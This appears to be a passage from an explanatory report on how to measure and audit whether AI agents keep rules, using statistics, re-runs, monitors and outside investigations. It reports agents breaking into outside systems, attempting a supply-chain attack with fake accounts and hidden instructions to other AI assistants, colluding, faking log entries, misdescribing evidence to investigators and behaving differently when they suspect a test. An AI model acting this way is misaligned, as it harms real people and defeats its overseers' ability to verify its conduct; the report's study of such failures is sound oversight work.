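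*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the scanner is weak. With 85% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1.25 points. If sensitivity drops to 20%, the same error changes it by almost seven points.

The formula fails when the scanner flags nothing, because the estimate is then zero or negative whatever the true rate, as Zhang and colleagues found with the coffee-ordering agent. They conclude that nobody can bound the true rate from such a result without human data. Human data make a bound possible if they show that the scanner catches some violations. If it had a 20% chance of catching each defective conversation, independently of the others, zero flags in 100 conversations would rule out a defect rate above about 15%. For the coffee-ordering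 agent, the scanner had caught none of the 23 known defects, so this calculation could not provide a bound.

The scanner's error rates must also be the same on the labelled logs as on the rest. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the correction remains unbiased under shifts that bias other methods. It can handle a change in how common violations are, but not a new kind of violation that the scanner can't recognise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the same assumption when it uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The labelled pairs all involved AI reviews, but the paper also applies the correction to pairs of human reviews, which it calls plausible but untested.

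Prediction-powered inference adjusts the violation rate that people found in a labelled sample, using the difference between the scanner's flag rate across all logs and its flag rate in the sample. If people find violations in 2% of a random sample, and the scanner flags 8% of the sample but only 7% of all logs, the sample probably has a higher violation rate than the logs as a whole. Subtracting the full one-percentage-point difference lowers the estimate to 1%. A partial adjustment, which can be more precise if the scanner is unreliable, gives an estimate between 1% and 2%.

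### Microsoft's fall from 8% to 0%

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a banking support agent that must verify a user's authorisation before it reads or changes sensitive customer data. The agent initially violated this requirement in 8% of test cases. A stronger warning in its instructions reduced the rate to 6%, and a fixed rule that software applied to the agent's tool calls reduced it to 0%.

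Microsoft compared the three versions on the same 72 prompts, and separately on 72 longer scenarios. A violation rate of 8% is about six violations in a set of 72. If the cases are a random sample of the requests that matter, finding no violations in 72 gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or 4.1%, so the result is compatible with one violation in every 25 requests. The bound would be 4.8% if the language model that judged the results detected only 85% of violations.

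The evidence that the rule helped is stronger than the evidence that it eliminated violations. All the versions received the same cases, so about six cases went from a violation to no violation, and none went the other way. If the rule had made no difference and each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all six would be improvements only 1.6% of the time.

Microsoft also tested the agent on 120 cases in which users tried to pressure it by claiming authority they hadn't proved. Two controls each reduced violations to zero, which gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the violation rate. But the agent wrongly handled 47% of legitimate requests with one control and 27% with the other, so counting only violations would have made the two controls look equally good.

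All the cases were synthetic, and Microsoft says they don't measure how often violations occur in real use. For the first rule, the software's design is better evidence of zero violations than the 72 cases. The software blocks the agent from seeing a record whenever the customer's risk category is on a list, so no such violation can occur if every tool call passes through the check and every category is correct. An auditor can test both conditions directly. The original agent also had a correct check for deposit accounts, but it failed because the services for loans, brokerage and client records never called the check.

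## What can repeating the experiments show?

A second team can check the September result in three ways. In a re-analysis, it reads the same 10,000 logs again. In a re-run, it gives the same agent the same tasks under the same conditions and reads the new logs. In a fresh experiment, it tests the same question differently, for example with new tasks in which the agent can't get a package it needs.

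| Repetition | What the second team reads | Statement it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-analysis | The September logs | The logs contain no violation. |
| Re-run | New logs from the same set-up | No violation will occur when the agent runs again under the same conditions. |
| Fresh experiment | New logs from a new set-up | No violation will occur when the agent runs again under other conditions. |

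None of these methods tests the claim that nobody noticed a violation, which the September team can settle by asking the people who read its logs. The claim that no violation occurred in any run is harder to verify. A re-analysis can refute it by finding a violation, but can't confirm it, because the second team's copy of the logs has the same gaps. A re-run can neither refute nor confirm it, since nothing the agent does in October changes what it did in September, but it can show where to look. If better logging in October reveals that the agent's background scripts open connections, the team has a reason to search September's firewall log for them.

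Repeating a run measures how often the agent tends to do something on that task. Suppose the end of run 212's log is missing, and the team repeats the task 1,000 times. If the agent contacts an outside address in 20 of the repeats, it does so about 2% of the time on this task. That doesn't establish whether it did so in run 212, and neither would 1,000 repeats with no outside contact. Similarly, the upload in run 6,412 still happened even if the agent never does it again in the repeats.

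### Reading the same logs again

A re-analysis is most useful when it differs from the first analysis. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs that it believed could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

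Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging but a weak test, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four may also have been unusually alike, since they all happened in exercises built by the same partner.

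Two analyses of the same logs can also disagree because the analysts made different choices. This may be why GPT-5 caught 87% of the reward hacking in one test on METR's labelled transcripts and 98% in another. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) lists some of these choices: which model judges the logs, what written criteria it uses, whether it judges single tool calls or longer chains of actions, and which statistics the analyst calculates. An analyst who reports the result of one combination may not realise that others would have given different results.

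Transect is an open-source program that records many of these choices. The user writes a file (the Spec) that describes the task and defines the categories of behaviour, and separately chooses the judging models and their settings. Some of Transect's scanners only extract recorded facts, such as when a person sent the agent a message. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing. For each label, Transect stores which model gave it, every answer if it was requested more than once, and any later change by a second, "verifier" model. A reviewer can trace a label back to the part of the transcript it came from and rebuild the report from the stored results without calling a model again.

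Pilditch and colleagues tested repeated classification on one run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a research paper. The same model, acting as judge, classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 474 of them (82%). This agreement shows how stable the judge's labels are but doesn't show whether they are accurate. In a second analysis, of why agents opened shared files, all five answers agreed for 78% of the records that the judge labelled. But 558 of the 922 records had no clear label, and the agreement figure covers less than a quarter of the data.

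Some of Transect's defaults would be risky for a team that checks a rule:

- If the user doesn't specify which attempts at a task to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one. An agent might fail honestly four times and then succeed by breaking the rule, or break it in the four failures, which Transect would then skip.
- The built-in scanner that divides a run into phases reads only the first few hundred characters of each message, along with the names of the tools. It can't tell which address the agent contacted.
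- The verifier sees the first judge's answer, so its agreement is not an independent confirmation.

A user can change the first setting and write a scanner that reads more. If the settings are recorded, a second team can find such limits without guessing why its results differ. To reproduce the analysis, the team also needs the transcripts, any custom code, and the versions of the software and models. Even then, the judges may give different labels the second time.

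### What a re-run needs

A re-run requires the whole system as well as the model:

| Ingredient | How it could differ in October |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The provider has updated the model behind the same name. |
| Instructions | Someone has edited the developer's instructions or the task. |
| Agent software | A new version shortens long transcripts in a different way. |
| Tools and environment | The package server has newer packages, or no longer breaks down. |
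| Settings | The agent has more time, or reasons for longer before it acts. |
| Safeguards | A filter blocks requests that it let through in September. |

Even with all of these unchanged, the agent won't do exactly the same thing twice, because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. One different token can lead to a different command, whose result then changes everything that follows. If an agent makes 100 decisions in a run and has a 99% chance of repeating each one, it has a 37% chance of repeating them all. Software can be set to always choose the most probable token, but small rounding differences that depend on how the hardware groups requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

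The second team should therefore compare rates, which requires many runs. In July 2026 the UK's AISI ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, 43 times on a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of these runs. At that rate, a single repeat would have about a 79% chance of showing no such actions. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 11% to 35%, so a second set of 43 runs with five violations, or with 14, would not contradict the first.

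### When nobody can run the model

If a provider withdraws a model, a second team can still re-analyse its logs but can't re-run the experiment. The same problem arises with models that a company never releases. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". Investigators from METR and Redwood Research could read transcripts of its runs but couldn't query it, so they couldn't measure how often it would join such an attack again or test whether clearer instructions would have stopped it.

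Testing a related model is a poor substitute for testing the one involved in an incident. In an experiment described below, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. A team that could run only the successor would conclude that this behaviour hardly ever occurs. Developers could avoid relying on a related model by keeping a working copy of any model involved in an incident, along with its agent software, and running outside investigators' tests on it.

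### The UK institute's replays

In the most serious of the nine runs, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

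In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked only because it believed they were simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) presents the follow-up work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) gives the full method. When an agent's transcript gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from there. The researchers resumed the exercise from a summary written just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. Another model invented the results of each tool call, so nothing reached the real internet.

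They tested zero, two, four and so on up to 16 clarifications, with 25 replays of each, or 225 per model. Mythos 5 went on attacking in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in three of 25. (They counted preparing an attack as attacking.)

The researchers also asked the models directly about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm, but it still attacked as often as before in the replays. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. The gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer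 was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", because it gave many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated and none that the maintainer was real. For example, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human developers often keep such files. This one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments are more likely to support a false conclusion than a true one. The finding that clarifications did not stop the attacks is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on interpreting the model's arguments.

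The 25 out of 25 does not mean that Mythos 5 nearly always attacks. The probability of an attack is

P(attack) = P(agent reaches this point) × P(agent attacks from this point),

and the replays measure only the second factor. The first can be small, because an agent reaches this point only after it has found a maintainer, planned the attack and written the code. The replays also can't establish exactly why the model attacked in July, since the original summary was different and the tool results were real.

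### A fresh experiment

The same researchers then tested whether the behaviour occurs elsewhere. They used 100 new simulated hacking exercises, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts, and recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
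| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Re-running the July exercise could not have shown that the behaviour extends to other targets and other companies' models. The attack rates in these experiments come from scenarios designed to tempt the agent, so they don't predict how often it would attack someone in ordinary use.

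Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, so GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the transcript length limit before the exercise was over.

### From 10,000 clean runs to the next million

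If the 10,000 September runs were independent, the agent broke the rule in none of them, and the readers would have recognised any violation, then by the rule of three the violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, at 95% confidence. That bound still allows about 300 violations in a million future runs under the same conditions.

Even another 10,000 clean runs are far from certain. At a rate of 0.03%, the agent would have a 95% chance of breaking the rule at least once in the next 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the probability of another clean set then depends on what someone believed beforehand. For a person who considered all rates from 0% to 100% equally likely, the chance that the next m runs are clean after n clean ones is

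(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

That is about 50% for the next 10,000 runs and 1% for the next million. Most people would start with more confidence than this in an agent trained to follow rules, but the extra confidence would come from what they already believed about the agent, not from the September runs.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described the general problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software that controls an aircraft may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only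 if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

Their argument applies to agents when the required violation rate is low enough. To bound the rate at one violation in a million runs, the September team would need about three million clean runs, which would take 25 years at 10,000 a month. The team could run many agents in parallel, as OpenAI did when it launched tens of thousands in July, but someone would still have to check the logs. The shortcut also has a counterpart for agents, which is to multiply two rates. If an agent attempts a forbidden connection in one run in 10,000 and the firewall fails in one run in 10,000, both happen in one run in 100 million, provided the two are independent. They are not independent if the agent looks for holes in the firewall.

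### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A test reveals more if it measures how close each case came to a violation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a given harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They can do this for a specific answer because the model calculates a probability for every word. If an answer has eight words and the model gives each a 10% chance, the whole answer has a probability of one in 100 million.

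Jones and colleagues then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Suppose it is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continued, the worst of a million prompts would produce the behaviour one time in 100, even though trying each of the first 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly have found nothing. They fitted a more careful curve to the highest values and found that such forecasts can work for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested.

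This is harder for an agent, because a violation can take many forms and depends on the results of earlier tool calls. The September team can't calculate the probability of an outside connection from a single log. It could estimate the probability by replaying each task many times, but that would again miss the rarest cases. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

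### When the tasks or the model change

The 0.03% upper bound on the violation rate applies only if conditions stay the same. If the 40 September runs that hit the package server outage were all clean, the upper bound on the violation rate during an outage is 7.2%. Suppose the server becomes less reliable and 10% of October's runs hit an outage. The agent could then break the rule in up to about 0.75% of runs, or 75 in 10,000, without contradicting the September result. With unchanged conditions, the upper bound would be three in 10,000.

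Such changes matter because agents often misbehave when they get stuck. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those whose tasks were unintentionally impossible. The incident also shows that runs are not always independent, since hundreds of agents joined the same attack after finding a shared message board. A thousand clean runs from before the board existed would have been little help in predicting the attack.

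The prediction can fail completely when the model changes. In the fresh experiment, GPT-5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 500 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of attempts, and treating each of the 100 scenarios as a single observation gives 3%. The next model in the table from the same company, GPT-5.6 Sol, made an attempt in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The bound for GPT-5.5 may well have been correct, but it did not apply to the other models.

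### When the model suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the fresh experiment, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though when asked afterwards, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time.

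Suppose the September agent also suspected a test in 96% of its runs, and that it never breaks the rule when it suspects one. Only the other 400 runs would then show how it behaves without suspicion. If those runs contain no violations, the upper bound on its violation rate without suspicion is about 0.75% instead of 0.03%, or up to about 7,500 violations in a million such runs. This is an extreme case, because an agent may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may follow the rule for other reasons.

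Evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased their covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5 because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test more often.

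A model's belief that its surroundings are fake can instead raise the rate of attacks, since attacking a simulated person harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real target. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss violations on these grounds, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while reasoning that the target was simulated. OpenAI also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

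The September team could search its logs for such reasoning and report the result separately for runs without it. The search would miss any suspicion that the agent doesn't write down. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internal workings. With that access, they can try to suppress the internal signals linked to suspicion and see whether the agent still follows the rule, which they can't do with only prompts and replies.

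## What can an outside auditor establish?

Outsiders have to ask a company for access to a model's internal workings, and usually for the logs as well. Most people who hear the September claim will never read the logs, so they depend on an auditor who has. What the auditor can establish depends on what the company hands over, who selects it, and how much of the result the company lets them publish.

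### What an assurance engagement requires

In an assurance engagement, an independent professional examines somebody else's statement so that third parties can rely on it with more confidence. ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the general international standard for such work on subjects other than past financial accounts. Among other things, it requires suitable criteria, obtainable evidence and independence:

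| Requirement | What it means | For the September claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed criteria | The yardstick is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended readers can look it up. | The network rule, the approved list and the definition of a violation, all fixed before anyone reads the logs |
| Obtainable evidence | The auditor expects to get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. | All 10,000 logs, the scheduler's list of runs and the firewall log |
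| Independence | The auditor has no interest or relationship that could influence the verdict, or appear to. | An auditor with no stake in the result and no close ties to the evaluators |

The standard allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively, for example that the rule held. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement is wrong. A limited conclusion about September would be close to saying that nobody noticed a violation, but it would come with a description of how thoroughly the auditor checked.

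Neither level is proof. Auditors of accounts also ignore errors too small to matter, which a claim of zero violations does not allow.

ISAE 3000 also normally requires an auditor to decline a job if the company's restrictions would prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion. Written statements from the company count as evidence, but they aren't enough on their own. A letter from the September team saying that it handed over every log would therefore not be enough alone to establish that it did.

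Suitable criteria are often missing in AI safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify. This is a serious problem for a claim like "the risk from our agents is low", but much less of one for the network rule, since a team can write down what would count as breaking it.

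### The Hugging Face investigation as an audit

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a useful case to compare with these requirements, though nobody presented it as an assurance engagement. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

On 29 July 2026 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they actively tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. That excluded message boards that agents had used in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

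These questions are about what happened. None is about whether every agent kept a stated rule, so the investigation had a subject but no criteria in the sense of ISAE 3000. It could therefore produce findings, but not a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted".

The evidence arrived in stages. OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days, then invited the investigators back twice, which made six days on its premises:

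| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | Too little for confident conclusions, as their first draft stated |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | That these transcripts contained only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | That they now had the vast majority of it, and that some agents had faked entries |

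OpenAI had selected the first 285 by searching for terms such as Hugging Face's web domain, the name of the message board and the vulnerabilities the agents used. That search would miss an agent that helped without leaving any of those terms in its transcript.

On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. According to METR, OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that the full data would take substantial extra time to reconstruct. OpenAI supplied the broader set after it checked the first and confirmed that it lacked most of the relevant activity. For the broader set, OpenAI used a simple search for the board's name, which the investigators could understand and test.

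The wider selection changed the investigators' understanding as well as the numbers. During the first two visits, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They then learned from the wider selection that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they would not have known this, or that some of the entries they already had were false.

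In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, there is a list of what METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. The team received only part of it:

| Access that METR considers necessary | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
| --- | --- |
| Running every model involved | Not the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
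| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct what happened | Nearly complete transcripts for the agreed period, from the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |

METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its team had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so it had to request each dataset. It also relied on OpenAI's word for some claims, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which the team saw almost no transcripts. The team noticed no redactions, which gives some support to the first claim, but it couldn't test the second.

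### Who did the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free API credits to run them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for three people to check.

METR reports several errors that the team didn't catch for some time. One reading agent left a large amount of data out of a figure. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A scan for falsified entries missed several cases that the investigators already knew about, including one by a leading agent on the board. When an agent searched all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims turned out to be unsupported when checked more closely.

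The reading agents were also too lenient. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description. The reading agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reading agent to review the behaviour, it moved the account further from the truth by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

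These could all be honest mistakes, but the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. In those runs, it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and METR thought that an agent reading about this cooperation might become more inclined to collude. The investigators did not notice any lies, but they weren't confident they would have caught them.

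The investigators read many board messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, some of them chosen at random, but these spot checks offered limited protection because the reading agents had usually picked out the transcript passages. A human who checks a passage can discover that the agent misdescribed it, but not that the agent left out other relevant passages. Planted violations, or a second reader from another company, would give some protection against such omissions.

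An auditor who relies on an expert, such as a property valuer, has to consider whether that expert is competent and objective. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had difficulty meeting either standard. The investigators argue that they had no practical alternative, because people could not have worked through so much material in the time available. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

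The investigators ran three scans for agents that tried to deceive people or avoid detection by them, and the clearest cases they found seemed fairly weak. They concluded that much stronger examples could still exist, especially if there were only a few. So although their transcripts covered over 90% of the relevant activity on the board, they could not have supported the universal claim that no agent seriously tried to deceive a human.

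### Objections to the terms

Critics complained that three people and six days were far too few, and that OpenAI had set the scope to leave out the most alarming events. Some objected to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once it became clear that the agents had begun cooperating before the period the investigators could examine properly.

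Others objected to OpenAI's control over the text. The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, it removed details of how the main model was trained and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, when the private version had more than 100. Its feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. These critics held that an investigation is not independent if the company can edit the report and decide not to invite the investigators back.

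The investigators replied that the causes of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope. Their report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. METR concedes part of the criticism. The investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their substantive claims.

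How much this matters depends on whether a finding is favourable to the company. An investigator who wants to stay on good terms with a company has no reason to exaggerate its failures, so the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack is credible despite the terms. The finding that agents rarely tried to evade people is more open to doubt, because a friendly investigator, a lenient reading agent and a restrictive company would all tend to favour it.

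Criticism of METR's independence goes beyond this investigation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic could end its access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

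METR's finances give less reason to doubt its independence. METR says it accepts no payment from companies for these assessments, relies on donations, and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove. Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, so on this point METR is arguably more independent than an accounting firm. It is less clear whether the free credits from OpenAI count as payment. They covered analysis rather than salaries, but the investigation would have been impossible without them, and OpenAI could have refused to provide them.

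The more important difference is that the law requires many companies to have their accounts audited, so they can replace an auditor they dislike but can't go without one. In 2026, an AI developer could choose not to invite an auditor at all.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outsider can also review a company's written argument instead of its logs. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it did neither.

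Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression, even if every sentence in it was true. The reviewers could correct that impression only with the examples Anthropic had chosen to include. They had not read the underlying logs, so the internal report may also have left out worse examples.

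On 14 October METR published an approach to risk assessments that rely on a company's internal material. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the transparency terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

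On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week stay, from 12 August to 29 October, to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work involved the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews.

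METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

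An auditor of the September runs might conclude that the rule held, only for the evaluators to redact the pages about the firewall. METR's terms would let the auditor disclose that those pages are missing and that the conclusion depends on them. Readers would then know that the conclusion rests on evidence they can't examine, but not whether the firewall log was complete. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, so secrecy alone doesn't disqualify an audit. But readers have to trust the auditor more, and the terms on which METR works make that harder for its critics.

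### Selected logs, all logs and independent records

For the September claim, the auditor's access determines which conclusions are possible. Suppose the auditor applies the agreed definition of a violation and reads without error:

| What the auditor receives | What follows if there are no violations in it |
| --- | --- |
| 300 logs chosen by the team | Those 300 logs contain no violation. Nothing follows about the other 9,700. |
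| 300 logs drawn at random by the auditor from all 10,000 | At 95% confidence, fewer than 98 of the 10,000 logs contain a violation. |
| All 10,000 logs | The logs contain no violation. |
| All 10,000 logs and a complete firewall log, with no route around the firewall | No violation occurred in any of the 10,000 runs. |

An auditor with poor access can't confirm a company's claim that its behavioural constraints held in every logged run, but can still disprove it with one authentic record of a violation.

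The first two rows involve the same amount of reading and differ only in who selects the logs. A team that wants to keep most of its logs private could still let the auditor choose which ones to read. The auditor should collect a hash of every log before naming the 300, so that the team can't alter a log undetected after learning that it is in the sample. The auditor also needs the scheduler's list of runs, because otherwise the team could leave out a run before the sample is drawn.

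An auditor's request for all the records can help uncover incidents before the audit begins. Anthropic, for example, found its models' fourth break-in while assembling material for METR.

Even with more access, auditors have limited time to read logs. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks have 1,100 hours. At half an hour per log, they could read 2,200 of the 10,000 September logs if they did nothing else. If those 2,200 were a random sample and all clean, the auditors could rule out 13 or more violations among the 10,000, but not 12. To go further, they would need software, which introduces errors, or a formal check of the complete firewall log, which takes a computer very little time.

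An auditor can learn more about compliance with the network rule from the firewall log than from months inside the company. Time inside the company is more useful for checking a rule against misleading users, because a firewall can't detect whether users are being misled.

None of the rows supports a prediction about October. To make one, the auditor would have to run the agent, which is why METR asks for access to the models as well as their transcripts.

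### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Both dates are at least a year later than first planned.

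For most systems, Article 12 states what logs are for but not which fields they must contain, so a log could comply and still omit the destination of a connection. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor could use those fields to check compliance with a rule that two people must verify every match. But even for these systems, Article 12 does not require a second, independently kept record, so a use that the system failed to log could go unnoticed.

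The September experiment would probably fall outside the article. A coding agent is not automatically a high-risk system, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Many of the incidents of 2026 began in tests of this kind.

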